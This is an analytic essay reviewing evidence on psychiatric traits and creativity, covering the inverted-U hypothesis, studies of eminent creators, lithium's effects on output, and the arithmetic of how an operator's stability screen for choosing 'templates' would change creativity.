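Divergent thinking tests predict creative achievement only weakly. Forthmann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.22, which means the tests explain about 5 per cent of the variation in what people achieve. Tse and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.47 from the original validation of the most widely used achievement questionnaire, but first studies of a new questionnaire often overstate such correlations. Johnson and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.30 with teachers' or classmates' ratings of creativity, and say that the tests have little relationship with becoming eminent.

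*The Road to Creative Achievement* examined how having ideas is connected to creative achievement. In its statistical model, openness, number of ideas and originality were related to achievement only through creative activities, meaning how much a person wrote, built or composed. The indirect effect of openness was about twice as large as that of number of ideas or originality. The same amount of activity was associated with more achievement among more intelligent people.

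If positive schizotypy helped people achieve things only by improving their divergent thinking, its correlation with achievement would be about 0.03 (0.14 × 0.22). For hypomania, by contrast, divergent thinking tests may understate the link with achievement. They last a few minutes and can't measure whether someone will work on a painting for six months, and ambition should matter most for that kind of persistence. Taylor's finding that mood disorders go with accomplishments and behaviour, but not with other measures of creativity, fits this, as does the small effect in Forthmann and colleagues' meta-analysis. On this evidence, the drive that accompanies bipolar risk is more likely than any special gift for having ideas to explain its link with creative careers.

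### Which styles would count as unstable?

Whether a screen would remove these styles depends on which of the four meanings of stability the operator uses. The evidence allows only a rough sorting, and some entries below are inferences from what the traits consist of.

| Style | Free of mental illness | Even mood | Steady output | Unchanging goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive schizotypy | Usually stable, with more anxiety and depression | Often unstable | Not studied | Not studied |
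| Weak filtering | Stable | Stable | Possibly unstable | Not studied |
| Hypomanic temperament | Stable unless an episode occurs | Unstable | Probably unstable | Ambitions seem to last |
| Negative schizotypy | Usually stable | Stable | Not studied | Not studied |

Hypomanic temperament is the only one of these styles that a test for even mood would reliably detect, because changeable mood is part of its definition. Its goals are its steadiest feature. Johnson and colleagues report that people with bipolar disorder keep their high ambitions when they are well, so a campaigner with this temperament might keep the same goals for decades while producing work in bursts. Whether treatment that removes the highs also removes the output is a separate question.

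Most people with positive schizotypy would pass a screen for diagnosed illness. However, *Adaptive and maladaptive features of schizotypy clusters in a community sample* reports that the trait predicts anxiety, depression, substance abuse and a history of mental health treatment. An operator who rejected anyone who had ever seen a psychiatrist would therefore exclude more people with the trait than one who screened only for diagnosed illness.

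Screening for calm may favour people with negative schizotypy, because their flat emotion can look like even mood. This trait goes with slightly less creativity. The same source links it to a lack of close relationships, which an operator who wants tireless workers may not mind. A questionnaire on mood alone couldn't distinguish a contented person from an emotionally flat one, but a few questions about friends and pleasures probably could.

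Openness to experience easily passes the tests for health and mood, but it might do worse on the test for unchanging goals. People who enjoy new ideas may be more willing to let those ideas change what they want, and an operator who cared most about stable goals might mark them down for it. None of the studies here followed open people long enough to find out whether their goals drift more than other people's.

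## How much is too much: the inverted U and the evidence on eminent creators

Most of the correlations between psychiatric traits and creativity are small, but a correlation only measures how well a straight line fits. Many psychologists suspect an inverted U, in which a little liability helps creative work and a lot harms it. If five equally large groups, from the lowest liability to the highest, scored 90, 100, 110, 100 and 90 on a creativity test, the correlation would be zero even though liability mattered a great deal. With an inverted U, the effect of screening for stability would depend on the cutoff. In this example, rejecting only the highest-liability group would raise the average score from 98 to 100, while keeping only the lowest-liability group would lower it to 90.

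### What the curve predicts

Forthmann and colleagues describe an inverted U for bipolar disorder in which divergent thinking peaks at a mild level of symptoms, short of a diagnosis, and is worse in people with no symptoms and in people who are severely ill. They also describe a genetic version, in which inherited risk improves creative thinking up to the point where signs of illness appear. Scientific American's *The Real Link Between Creativity and Mental Illness* similarly raises the possibility that healthy relatives inherit a "watered-down version" of the illness.

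To test the genetic version of the inverted-U hypothesis, researchers would have to measure liability and creativity in a large group that included many well people with high liability. The results would support the hypothesis if creativity peaked at intermediate liability and began to fall among people who were not ill. They would count against it if creativity stayed flat or kept rising with liability among everyone who stayed well.

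Nobody has run that test on a large scale. The closest evidence, which concerns symptoms, offers little support for the inverted U. In the meta-analysis by Forthmann and colleagues, people with diagnosed bipolar disorder whose mood was normal did about as well at divergent thinking as people with mild traits and no diagnosis. Only people who were currently depressed did clearly worse.

### A plain handicap gives the same pattern

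The most popular evidence for the inverted U is that patients hold fewer creative jobs than their healthy relatives, but a more ordinary explanation fits the figures equally well. In the larger Swedish register study, the odds ratio for holding a creative job was 1.26 for siblings of people with schizophrenia and 0.75 for the patients themselves. If something in these families, whether genes or a house full of books, raises every member's odds of a creative job by 26 per cent, and schizophrenia then cuts a person's odds by 40 per cent, the patients' odds ratio would be 1.26 × 0.6, or 0.76.

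Suppose one sister in a family of acrobats has broken her back. She performs less often than most people and her siblings perform more often, but this doesn't show that a hairline fracture is good for acrobatics.

The two explanations make different predictions about well siblings from the same family. If illness only reduces creativity, and the family advantage is unrelated to liability, a well sibling with a high polygenic score should be no more creative than a well sibling with a low one. Under the inverted U, creativity should rise and then fall with the score even among siblings who never become ill. The excess of creative jobs is smaller among cousins than among siblings, but both explanations predict that.

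If the handicap explanation is right, an operator choosing templates could take the low-risk sibling from a creative family and lose nothing. Rejecting the whole family because of its psychiatric history would then be a mistake.

### Have the risk genes paid for themselves?

An inverted U would also help explain why genetic variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia persist. The illness usually begins at the age when people start families, and patients have fewer children than other people, so natural selection ought to have made these variants rarer. One possible explanation is balancing selection, in which the variants survive because they benefit carriers who stay well. Creativity is one candidate for that benefit, partly because some researchers have linked it to having more sexual partners.

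A small benefit would be enough. If one person in a hundred falls ill and has one child fewer than average, the other 99 could make up the loss by having an average of about 0.01 more children each.

The rival explanation for why risk variants persist is mutation load. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and so many genes affect the brain that new mutations may appear about as fast as selection removes old ones. On this view the risk variants are harmful and have no offsetting advantage.

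The evidence on numbers of children favours mutation load over balancing selection, at least for schizophrenia. Researchers have reported fewer children among both patients and their relatives, whereas balancing selection would require the relatives to have more than average. Variants associated with creative work also tend to go with fewer children. But this evidence comes from modern societies with contraception and long careers, so we can infer little from it about how many children a gifted storyteller would have had thirty thousand years ago.

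Neither theory settles what we would lose by screening. Balancing selection could have worked through a benefit other than creativity. For example, one proposal treats bipolar disorder as an adaptation to long winters, and another treats schizophrenia as a side effect of language. A variant could also help people write poems without leading them to have more children.

### Juda's artists and scientists

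An operator choosing a thousand templates from a population of millions would look among the most accomplished people, and average differences may be a poor guide to them. A blog post (Oxford University Press, 2015) similarly objects that the Swedish and Icelandic studies counted people who are not creative in the sense that Henri Matisse or Maya Angelou was. This is a little unfair to the Icelandic researchers, who counted members of national artists' societies, but few people in any register are eminent.

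The psychiatrist Adele Juda made one of the earliest systematic studies of eminent people. According to *The highly gifted persons study by Adele Juda 1927-1955*, she worked on it from 1927 to 1944, and the plan came from Ernst Rüdin, the racial hygienist who directed the research institute in Munich. That is an ugly origin, but her way of choosing people was better than much of what came later. In *The Creative Personality* (1979), the psychiatrist Eliot Slater, who knew her, explains that she asked experts to list the greatest German-speaking people in their own field born since 1650, judging by achievement alone. Chemists chose the chemists, for example, and musicologists chose the composers. Her sample was 113 artists and 181 scientists.

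Juda classed 27 per cent of the artists and 19 per cent of the scientists as "psychopaths", meaning people with markedly abnormal personalities, compared with the 10 per cent or so she would have expected in the general population. Severe illness was much rarer. *Contributions to a Pathography of the Musicians* gives her figure for schizophrenia among the artists as 2.8 per cent, or about three people, and reports no manic-depressive illness among them.

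Slater thought that psychosis was only slightly more common among Juda's subjects than in ordinary people, while Juda described it as much more common and put manic-depressive illness among the scientists at ten times the usual rate. With so few cases, both descriptions are defensible. Juda concluded that psychosis damaged creative ability but that milder emotional instability and tension sometimes stimulated it, which is roughly the inverted U pattern. She also stressed that many of her subjects had been perfectly healthy.

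### Thirty writers in Iowa, 47 in Britain

For *Creativity and Mental Illness*, Andreasen (1987) spent 15 years interviewing, in person, 30 writers who had taught at the Iowa Writers' Workshop, 27 of them men. She also interviewed 30 controls, such as lawyers and hospital administrators, matched for age, sex and education. Twenty-four of the writers had suffered from a mood disorder at some time, compared with nine of the controls. Thirteen writers and three controls had had some form of bipolar disorder. None of the 60 had schizophrenia. Two of the writers killed themselves during the study.

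Mood disorders were also more common in the writers' families, affecting 21 of 116 parents and siblings against three of 121 in the control families. Thirty-two of the writers' relatives had done creative work, from teaching music to writing novels, against 16 of the controls' relatives. Many worked outside literature, which Andreasen took as a hint that families pass on something more general than literary talent.

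Andreasen knew who the writers were when she made her diagnoses, and she learned about the relatives from the participants themselves. Writers may be quicker than lawyers to notice depression in a brother, or to call him creative. She points out that she had expected to find schizophrenia, so she can't simply have seen what she was looking for. Skeptic's *The Persistent Myth of the Mad Genius* claims that she admitted her results were not statistically significant, but her main results, the differences in mood disorder and in bipolar disorder, were significant. Only the differences in the subtypes were not.

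The bipolar result is fragile, though. Nine of the 13 bipolar writers had bipolar II disorder, under a definition that Andreasen calls broad. If four of those nine had just missed meeting it, nine writers and three controls would have had a bipolar diagnosis, and a difference of that size was not significant in her data.

For *Mood Disorders and Patterns of Creativity in British Writers and Artists*, Jamison (1989) selected 47 people who had won awards such as the Booker or the Queen's Gold Medal for Poetry, or who belonged to the Royal Academy. She asked whether they had ever had treatment for a mood disorder, and 38 per cent had. She compared this with lifetime rates in the general population of about 1 per cent for bipolar disorder and 5 per cent for depression. About half of the 18 poets had received treatment, as had five of the eight playwrights, but only one of the eight painters and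 sculptors. The only participants who had needed treatment for mania were three of the poets.

Jamison used no diagnostic criteria, so her figures partly measure willingness to see a psychiatrist. Her only control group was five biographers. She acknowledges that painters may be less inclined than writers to seek help that consists largely of talking. That alone may explain the gap between the two groups.

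Nearly nine in ten of her participants described bouts of intense creative work, usually lasting a week or more, with quicker thoughts, more confidence and less need for sleep. These bouts resembled hypomania in mood and thinking, but rarely brought the talkativeness or spending sprees that get hypomanic people into trouble. Among participants who had been treated for a mood disorder, however, output peaked three or four months before and after the peak in mood. Most of Andreasen's writers also said that they wrote when their mood was normal. If these memories are accurate, output falls when mood rises too high, as the inverted U predicts.

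### Lives that make good biographies

To study larger numbers of eminent people, researchers have turned to biographies. In *Creative achievement and psychopathology*, Ludwig (1992) studied every suitable person whose biography the *New York Times Book Review* had reviewed between 1960 and 1990, a total of 1,005 people in 18 professions. Patterns of disorder differed between professions. About three quarters of the poets and fiction writers had serious psychological symptoms as adults, compared with between a quarter and a third of the natural scientists, soldiers and business people.

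However, publishers like dramatic lives, so a contented novelist is less likely to get a biography, let alone one that is reviewed. Most people in Ludwig's sample were selected in this way, which makes comparisons between professions safer than comparisons with the public. Comparisons between professions still assume that biographers treat poets and generals alike, but a biographer who expects poets to suffer will look harder for evidence of it.

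Biographers also get things wrong. When Slater and a colleague reviewed 27 of Juda's composers, they changed the verdict on three. Juda had classed Schubert as abnormal because the standard accounts made him an irresponsible bohemian who dashed off his songs. Scholars had since found drafts that showed how hard he worked, and Slater judged him normal. Beethoven's verdict changed from normal to abnormal after research on how he had treated his nephew. Slater also thought that an abnormal trait could help a composer, hamper him or make no difference. In his view, Wagner's taste for self-dramatisation served his operas, Bruckner's compulsion to count things made some of his music monotonous, and Johann Strauss's fear of heights had no visible effect on his waltzes.

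Dolan (2024), in *New evidence on the 'mad genius' theory*, describes a study by Feist, Dostal and Kwan that dealt with part of the problem. It covered 104 eminent artists, 68 scientists and 27 athletes, who served as a control for fame, and the raters did not know whose life they were reading. They judged that nearly 60 per cent of the artists had had at least one mental disorder, against 48 per cent of the athletes and 35 per cent of the scientists. There were so few athletes that, by a simple test, the gap between them and the artists could easily be chance. When the raters included probable cases, the gap widened to 83 against 59 per cent, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Fame, or whatever earns a person a long biography, seems to account for a good part of the mental disorder that earlier writers attributed to genius.

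### Simonton's paradox

These studies seem to conflict with the many findings that creative people are mentally healthy. Dean Keith Simonton argues in *The Mad-Genius Paradox* that both can be true. Creative people as a group may be healthier than everyone else, while the most creative among them are less healthy than the less creative ones.

The argument depends on how unevenly people produce creative work. By Lotka's law, the number of people who produce *n* works is proportional to 1/*n*². For every hundred people who publish one work, about 25 publish two, 11 publish three and one publishes ten. Simonton (2014), in *Can creative productivity be both positively and negatively correlated with psychopathology?*, combines this law with a hypothetical risk of mental disorder. The risk is zero for people with one work and rises by ten percentage points with each further work, to 90 per cent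 for people with ten. The table is calculated from these two formulas.

| Works per person | People | People with a disorder | Works | Works by people with a disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.5 | 50 | 5 |
| 3 or 4 | 17.4 | 4.1 | 58.3 | 14.2 |
| 5 to 10 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 84.6 | 51.5 |
| All | 155 | 13.8 | 292.9 | 70.7 |

Only 9 per cent of these creators have a disorder, compared with about 46 per cent of the general population in the survey that Simonton uses, so creators as a group appear mentally healthier than other people. But more than half of the creators with five or more works have a disorder.

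The last column matters most to an operator. A screen that rejected everyone with a disorder would remove 9 per cent of the creators and 24 per cent of the works. Among the ten-work creators, it would remove nine in ten. Screening could therefore exclude many of the most productive people, who would supply the templates, even if the link between disorder and creativity looks harmless or reversed on average.

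Simonton offers two reasons why the most productive creators might be less healthy. The traits behind great creativity, such as weak filtering, may raise the risk. Or a career of public work may wear people down, since prolific artists get more hostile reviews. In Ludwig's data, only about a third of the eminent poets and fiction writers had serious symptoms as teenagers. This gives the second idea a little support, but mood disorders often begin in early adulthood anyway. If the career causes the illness, an operator could keep the talent without it by scanning people before they became famous.

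### What 204 famous men can tell us

Simonton made up those numbers to show that the paradox is possible, but he has also looked for it in history. Post (1994) used biographies of famous men to rate their psychopathology as none, mild, marked or severe. Post (1996), a later study of writers, explains that the earlier study left out women because there were too few adequate biographies of them. Simonton matched 204 of the men with independent eminence scores from 1 to 100. Across all 204, the correlation between psychopathology and eminence was −0.07, which could easily be chance.

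He then fitted a separate curve for each field. The next table shows the predicted eminence at each level of psychopathology, based on the formulas in his slides, *The mad-genius controversy* (2015).

| Field | Men | None | Mild | Marked | Severe | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 42 | 40 | 54 | 50 | 28 | 11% |
| Composers | 50 | 13 | 20 | 22 | 19 | 4% |
| Thinkers | 23 | −2 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 17% |
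| Artists | 40 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 4% |
| Writers | 49 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 19 | 3% |

(An eminence of −2 is impossible, which shows how loosely the curves fit.) Eminence follows an inverted U for scientists and composers. For writers and artists, it keeps rising up to severe psychopathology, and for thinkers it levels off near the top. Simonton, in *Abstracts 400-599*, reports the same shapes for the published version, with the peak at the least psychopathology for scientists and the most for thinkers.

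This is the best direct evidence on the inverted U among eminent people, and it is weak. The slides report a highly significant result for all the fields together, but much of that probably reflects the scientists' higher eminence scores overall. In a standard test on the slides' figures, none of the five curves differs reliably from a flat line. The ratings in the arts are also probably biased. More famous painters have more biographies, which record more of their bad days, so eminence alone could raise a painter's rating from mild to marked.

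The evidence for the other half of the paradox, that creative people in general are healthier than others, varies by field. Danish academics had less than half the usual odds of a mental disorder, but Swedish authors, most of whom were not famous, had about twice the usual odds of schizophrenia and of bipolar disorder. For science, the curve suggests that an operator could reject candidates with severe symptoms and lose little, but might lose something by rejecting those with mild or marked symptoms. For literature, predicted eminence was highest at the severe end, so a screen might lose good candidates at any level of symptoms, and nobody has enough data to say how many.

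## What happens when unstable minds are treated: lithium and creative output

Studies based on registers, polygenic scores and biographies compare different people, so any gap in creativity between two groups might come from some other difference between them. Treatment is closer to an experiment, because researchers can compare what the same person produces before and after a psychiatrist steadies their mood.

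### What lithium does, and why people stop taking it

Patients take lithium as a salt, usually lithium carbonate. Psychiatrists use it to control manic episodes and then, over years of steady doses, to delay later episodes and make them milder. Biasi, Dahl and Moser (2025), in *Career Effects of Mental Health*, cite research in which 60 to 70 per cent of people with bipolar disorder lost their manic symptoms on lithium, and in which suicide was about one-seventh as common among those who took it.

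Many people stop taking lithium anyway. The review *Lithium side effects and toxicity* reports that patients name mental slowness as the side effect most likely to make them stop. But it also notes that they may be wrong to blame lithium. Bipolar disorder itself dulls thinking, even between episodes, and patients who no longer have highs also lose the unusual sharpness that came with them.

Many patients value those highs. The psychiatrist Gordon Parker asks new patients about them, and in *Impact of mood stabilizers on creativity* (2023) he writes that about 80 per cent of those with a likely bipolar condition say they feel more creative when high. In one of his samples, 76 per cent of people with bipolar I disorder and 86 per cent with bipolar II said they functioned better in that state. One patient, in her last year of school, had eight weeks to write six essays. She became hypomanic,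 wrote all six in three days with almost no sleep, and got top grades. Parker doubts that this shows greater creativity. She had more energy and enthusiasm, and her marks were no worse than usual and sometimes better, so the clearest effect was on speed.

### Twenty-four artists

The best-known study of lithium and art is Schou's *Artistic Productivity and Lithium Prophylaxis in Manic-Depressive Illness* (1979). Schou questioned 24 artists with manic-depressive illness (now called bipolar disorder) whose episodes lithium had prevented or clearly weakened. Twelve said they produced more during treatment, six the same and six less.

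Schou's result is weak evidence that lithium helps artists, though people often cite it for that. If the 18 artists who noticed a change had been equally likely to report an increase or a decrease, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur about one time in four. Schou also chose only people for whom the drug had worked, so the sample left out artists who got side effects without benefit.

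The artists were also judging their own output from memory. An artist who has escaped a run of depressions may feel productive because she feels well, while one who misses his highs may remember the nights of frantic work and forget how much of it he threw away. Counting finished paintings, asking critics to rate them, or including a comparison group of artists who weren't taking lithium would have helped. Parker adds an objection from Goodwin and Jamison's textbook, that the study was brief and that patients seem to adapt in part to lithium's mental effects.

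Schou suggested that lithium's effect on an artist's output may depend on the severity and type of illness, the person's sensitivity to the drug, and whether he or she has learned to make use of manic episodes. This is plausible, since a painter who loses half of every year to depression has far more to gain from treatment than one who does most of her work during mild highs.

### Stopping the drug for two weeks

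A few researchers have avoided self-report by briefly taking patients off lithium and testing them. In *Effects of lithium carbonate on associative productivity and idiosyncrasy in bipolar outpatients*, 22 patients in normal mood wrote down word associations at weekly sessions while taking lithium, then during two weeks on a placebo, then for two weeks after restarting lithium. Off lithium they produced more associations, and more unusual ones. Both effects reversed when they restarted the drug, which rules out practice as the explanation, since practice would have kept the scores rising.

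Kocsis (1993), in *Neuropsychologic Effects of Lithium Discontinuation*, tested 46 stable outpatients on and off lithium, without their knowing when they were off it. Off the drug, they produced more associations, remembered more and tapped their fingers faster. The effect seemed larger in patients who were younger, less depressed and had more lithium in their blood.

In *Effects of Lithium on Cognitive Performance* (2009), Wingo, Wingo and colleagues pooled these two groups of patients with 14 healthy young men who had taken lithium for two weeks. On the tests of association, which they labelled "creativity", people scored 0.33 standard deviations lower on lithium (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.64), or about five points on a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. This estimate is based on only 82 people. Across all 12 studies in the meta-analysis, lithium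 also slightly impaired the learning of word lists but had no clear effect on attention, planning or speed of thought.

There are several reasons not to read the 0.33 as the price of stability.

- Part of it may be slow hands. In the two patient studies lithium slowed movement by 0.62 standard deviations, nearly twice its effect on associations, and at least some of the patients wrote their answers down. Anyone who writes fewer words in the time allowed will probably also get to fewer of the odd ones, which tend to come late.
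- Part of it may be the illness returning. Faedda, Tondo and colleagues (1993) report in *Outcome after rapid vs gradual discontinuation of lithium treatment in bipolar disorders* that stopping long-term lithium carries a high risk of early relapse, particularly into mania, and that the risk in the first year was about four times higher after a rapid stop than after a gradual one. The patients in the association studies stopped for only two weeks, and their mood ratings looked normal, but a slight lift in mood could still have loosened their associations.
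- The samples leave out people who hated the drug. The 22 outpatients had been taking lithium for more than nine years on average, and the 46 for about six. Patients who felt that it ruined their thinking had probably quit long before, so the true cost for them could be higher.

Rebound and motor slowing would make the estimated drop in fluency of 0.33 standard deviations too large, and missing patients would make it too small. Nobody knows which error is larger. The estimate also comes from a few minutes of word association. Even if the correlation of 0.22 between divergent thinking and achievement were entirely causal, a drop of that size would lower expected achievement by about 0.07 standard deviations.

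### Do other drugs cost less?

Parker thinks mood stabilisers differ in their risk to thinking, which would suggest that steadying a mood does not always reduce the flow of ideas. He ranks lithium as the riskiest, followed by carbamazepine and valproate, which carry a slight risk, and then lamotrigine, which seems to have none. The last three are also epilepsy drugs.

The ranking mostly concerns memory, word-finding and speed, because hardly anyone has studied creativity. Parker found one relevant comparison, in which seven patients switched from lithium to valproate and had fewer problems with thinking, motivation and creativity afterwards. He also describes a woman with epilepsy who, after starting lamotrigine, began writing 10 to 15 poems a day, which the medical report called compulsive versifying.

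Parker's own randomised trial compared lithium with lamotrigine over 20 weeks in people with bipolar II disorder. Half of those who completed it on lithium had severe cognitive side effects, such as slowed thinking and trouble finding words, even though their blood lithium levels were in the intended range. These effects are much worse than the "minor" ones that Wingo and colleagues describe. The patients may explain the difference, since Parker suspects that lithium dulls people with bipolar II more than people with bipolar I. The measure may also explain it, since people may notice problems in daily life that a short test misses.

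If lamotrigine steadies mood without dulling thought, the loss of fluency on lithium is a side effect of lithium itself, not of a steadier mood. But the two drugs are not equivalent. Lithium has the strongest record of controlling mania, so patients on a gentler drug may keep more of their highs as well as more of their ideas.

### Denmark after 1976

The best evidence on what treatment does over a working life comes from Denmark, which approved lithium as a maintenance treatment for bipolar disorder in 1976. Doctors had previously relied mostly on sedatives, which did little.

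Biasi and colleagues reasoned that the approval of lithium helped some people more than others only because of when they were born. Bipolar disorder typically begins at around 20, so a Dane born in 1957 could take lithium from the start of the illness, while one born in 1950 may have been ill for several years without it. The researchers studied the earnings from 1995 to 2015 of 3.1 million people born between 1940 and 1977, of whom 34,331 had bipolar disorder. They compared people with the disorder with their own siblings and tested whether the earnings gap was smaller for those who reached 20 after the approval. Falling stigma or other changes over those decades might have made work easier for everyone with a psychiatric illness, so they also subtracted the change among people with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

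| Gap between people with bipolar disorder and the comparison group | No lithium at 20 | Lithium available at 20 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of earning nothing in a given year | 20.6 points higher | 16.1 points higher | 22% |
| Earnings in years with some work | 50% lower | 40% lower | 20% |
| Chance of receiving disability pay in a given year | 22.6 points higher | 13.9 points higher | 38% |

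Among people who worked, early access also raised the chance of being in the top tenth of earners by about a quarter. It did not get more people through college. Most of the gain came from people being well enough to work.

The estimates are less precise than they look. The researchers did not know who took lithium in the 1970s, only who was young enough to have been offered it early. Older patients could also take it later in life, so the table understates the difference between treatment and no treatment. But psychological therapies and other drugs also improved after 1976, and the gap kept narrowing among people born well into the 1970s, so lithium can't explain the whole change. The estimates have also shrunk since an earlier working paper by Biasi and colleagues, which put the share of the disability gap closed at more than half.

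The researchers scored each occupation for how much artistic work it involves. People with bipolar disorder who had no early access to treatment held jobs that were slightly less artistic than those of the comparison group, and access did not change this. If steadier moods had reduced people's interest in art, or their ability to make a living from it, some of them should have moved into other jobs. However, the records would not show whether a painter who kept painting produced duller work.

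The benefits of treatment were smallest for people whose parents were in the richest quarter. Their estimated gain in employment was zero, though this estimate is very uncertain. Danes in creative jobs come disproportionately from rich families, so treatment may have added fewer working years to creative careers than to the average career.

### Fewer ideas a day, more days

Treatment can therefore slow the flow of ideas and still increase the amount of finished work. Suppose a novelist writes 300 good pages in a healthy year, and lithium cuts that to 270. If she would lose one year in five to illness without the drug, she would average only 240 pages a year, so lithium increases her output. If she would lose one year in twenty, she would average 285, so lithium reduces it. The drug increases her output when the share of working time it saves is larger than the share by which it slows her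 writing.

The Danish figures give a rough idea of the time saved. Early access prevented about four or five years without earnings in every hundred. That count misses shorter losses, such as a three-month depression in the middle of a working year. Earnings in working years rose by about a fifth, probably in part because patients lost fewer of those months. For the typical patient, this looks like a good trade for a modest loss of fluency. But it compares earnings with word associations, and nobody has followed a group of writers or composers and counted the works they finished.

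The highs that patients fear losing may also be less creative than they feel. The systematic review *Creativity in bipolar disorder* found that patients who were depressed, or who had manic and depressive symptoms at once, did worst on tests of creativity, and that manic patients did no better than those in normal mood. The meta-analysis by Forthmann and colleagues also found that depressed patients did worst. The underlying studies were poor, and most measured a single aspect of creativity. Still, the results suggest that a treatment which removed both extremes would take away patients' least creative periods without taking away their most creative ones, except in people who, like some of Schou's artists, have learned to use their highs.

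### Why patients can't settle the question for healthy carriers

Treatment helps by preventing illness, and a healthy person with a high liability to bipolar disorder has no illness to prevent. Biasi and colleagues studied the healthy siblings of people with bipolar disorder, who are more likely than average to work in creative jobs. About 13 per cent of these siblings earned nothing in a given year, against 11 per cent of the population, and the arrival of lithium made no clear difference to them. Making such people steadier could save them very little working time. If it also slowed their ideas, they would get almost nothing in return.

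Choosing a different person also differs from treating one. A woman who starts lithium at 30 keeps her genes, her vocabulary, her ambition and whatever she learned during ten years of extreme moods. She still has the liability, and the drug only suppresses its worst effects. If she continues to write well, we learn that a person can have the liability, an even mood and new ideas at once, but not how well someone born without the liability would write.

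Lithium's side effects are a poor guide to naturally steady people for a similar reason. The drug slows the fingers and weakens memory for word lists, and there is no reason to think that naturally calm people have slower fingers than others. To learn what steadiness alone does to a healthy mind, researchers would have to steady the moods of healthy people who carry bipolar risk and follow their work for years. The closest existing evidence comes from the 14 young men who took lithium for two weeks. Their associations fell by 0.26 standard deviations, which could easily be chance in so small a group, and nobody knew whether any of them carried the risk.

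## The arithmetic of selection: how much creativity a stability screen would remove

When an operator selects people for stability instead of treating them, the amount of creativity lost depends on how strongly instability and creativity are correlated, which researchers have roughly estimated, and on how strict the screen is, which the operator decides. A very strict screen can remove a lot of creativity even if the correlation is weak.

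### Rejecting people with ill relatives

Suppose an operator rejects anyone with a parent, sibling or child who has bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. If one person in 80 has one of the disorders and each patient has four close relatives, about 5 per cent of candidates would be rejected. Suppose also that these candidates are 1.4 times as likely as the others to do creative work, and that 1 per cent of the others do it.

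Of 10,000 candidates, 9,500 have no ill relatives, and 95 of those then do creative work. The other 500 have ill relatives, and 7 of them do creative work. The screen removes 7 of the 102 creative workers, or 6.9 per cent, but rejecting 500 candidates at random would remove about 5 per cent. An operator who still fills every place should look at the rate of creative work among the remaining candidates, which falls from 1.02 to 1.00 per cent, a relative drop of about 2 per cent. If candidates with ill relatives are only 1.1 times as likely as the others to do creative work, the relative drop is about 0.5 per cent.

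The next table applies the same calculation to the published register figures. Odds ratios approximate ratios of rates here because creative jobs are rare.

| Relatives | How much likelier to do creative work | Creative workers removed | Fall in the rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, schizophrenia, Sweden | 1.51 | 7.4% | 2.5% |
| Siblings, schizophrenia, Sweden | 1.26 | 6.2% | 1.3% |
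| Siblings, bipolar disorder, Sweden | 1.20 | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Siblings, bipolar disorder, Denmark | 1.11 | 5.5% | 0.5% |

At Danish rates, an operator who picked 10,000 people at random would get about 147 creative workers with no screen and 144 in the worst of these cases. Even among authors, the group with the strongest link, most would pass a screen for illness itself. Authors have about 2.2 times the usual odds of bipolar disorder, and about 6 Swedes in 1,000 have been in hospital with it, so rejecting those patients would remove about 1.3 per cent of authors.

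These calculations assume that the operator chooses at random among the people who pass, and that a creative job is a fair sign of creativity. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the losses are so small that only very large errors would matter. The loss would be larger if the operator also rejected people with an ill uncle or cousin. If this removed a quarter of all candidates, a ratio of 1.1 would lower the rate by 2.4 per cent.

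### Choosing people for the trait

An operator might prefer to test the candidates themselves. To estimate the cost, put stability and creativity on scales where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and let *r* be the correlation between instability and creativity. If the relation is a straight line, people who are one standard deviation more stable than average will be *r* standard deviations less creative, on average. Averaging over everyone the operator keeps gives

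loss in average creativity = *r* × *i*

where *i*, the selection intensity, is the average stability of the people kept. Animal breeders use a formula of this kind for what they call a correlated response. If they select cows for milk alone, fertility changes too, because the two traits are correlated.

When stability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), *i* equals the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the share of people kept. Keeping the most stable 1 per cent requires a cutoff 2.33 standard deviations above average, where the curve's height is 0.0267, so *i* is 0.0267 ÷ 0.01, or 2.67. With an *r* of 0.15, average creativity falls by 0.15 × 2.67, or 0.40 standard deviations. That is 6 points on a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

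The loss among highly creative people is much larger, because a small shift in a bell curve greatly changes the number of people far out in its tail. The table assumes an *r* of 0.15 throughout.

| Who the operator keeps | Selection intensity | Fall in average creativity (standard deviations) | People above 130, per 10,000 | People above 145, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 228 | 135 |
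| All but the least stable 5% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 216 | 125 |
| The more stable half | 0.80 | 0.12 | 164 | 84 |
| The most stable 10% | 1.75 | 0.26 | 112 | 49 |
| The most stable 1% | 2.67 | 0.40 | 77 | 30 |

The strictest screen removes two thirds of the people above 130 and nearly four fifths of those above 145. Rejecting only the least stable 5 per cent lowers the average very little, but removes about one in thirteen of the people above 145.

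The right value of *r* depends on what the operator means by stability. Published correlations, mostly from the meta-analyses of cognitive styles, give these results for an operator who keeps only the best-scoring 1 per cent on each measure:

| What the operator selects for | Correlation of that measure with creativity | Change in average creativity (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bipolar disorder | −0.22 | −0.59 |
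| Low positive schizotypy | −0.14 | −0.37 |
| Low schizotypy of every kind | −0.07 | −0.19 |
| Low score for depressed mood | +0.06 | +0.16 |
| Low negative schizotypy | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| High well-being | +0.14 | +0.37 |

So the formula can give a gain in creativity as easily as a loss. An operator who selected for contentment and ordinary beliefs might see little net change. The figure for bipolar risk is probably too high, since it partly reflects people's own ratings of their creativity.

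Selecting on DNA would lower average creativity less. The Icelandic results for artists' societies correspond to an *r* of about 0.05 for each of the two polygenic scores, so keeping the 1 per cent of people with the lowest scores would lower the average by 0.13 standard deviations. It would also leave about a third fewer members of artists' societies, if the Icelandic odds ratio of 1.17 per standard deviation held all the way down to the lowest scores. Very few people belong to such a society, so this loss would also be at the top end of the range of creativity.

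### If the line is curved or the tests are poor

The formula fails if creativity rises and then falls as symptoms become more severe. *The Association Between Schizophrenia Risk Variants and Creativity* cites a meta-analysis of 42 studies in which one or two minor symptoms of schizophrenia were associated with more creativity and severe symptoms with less.

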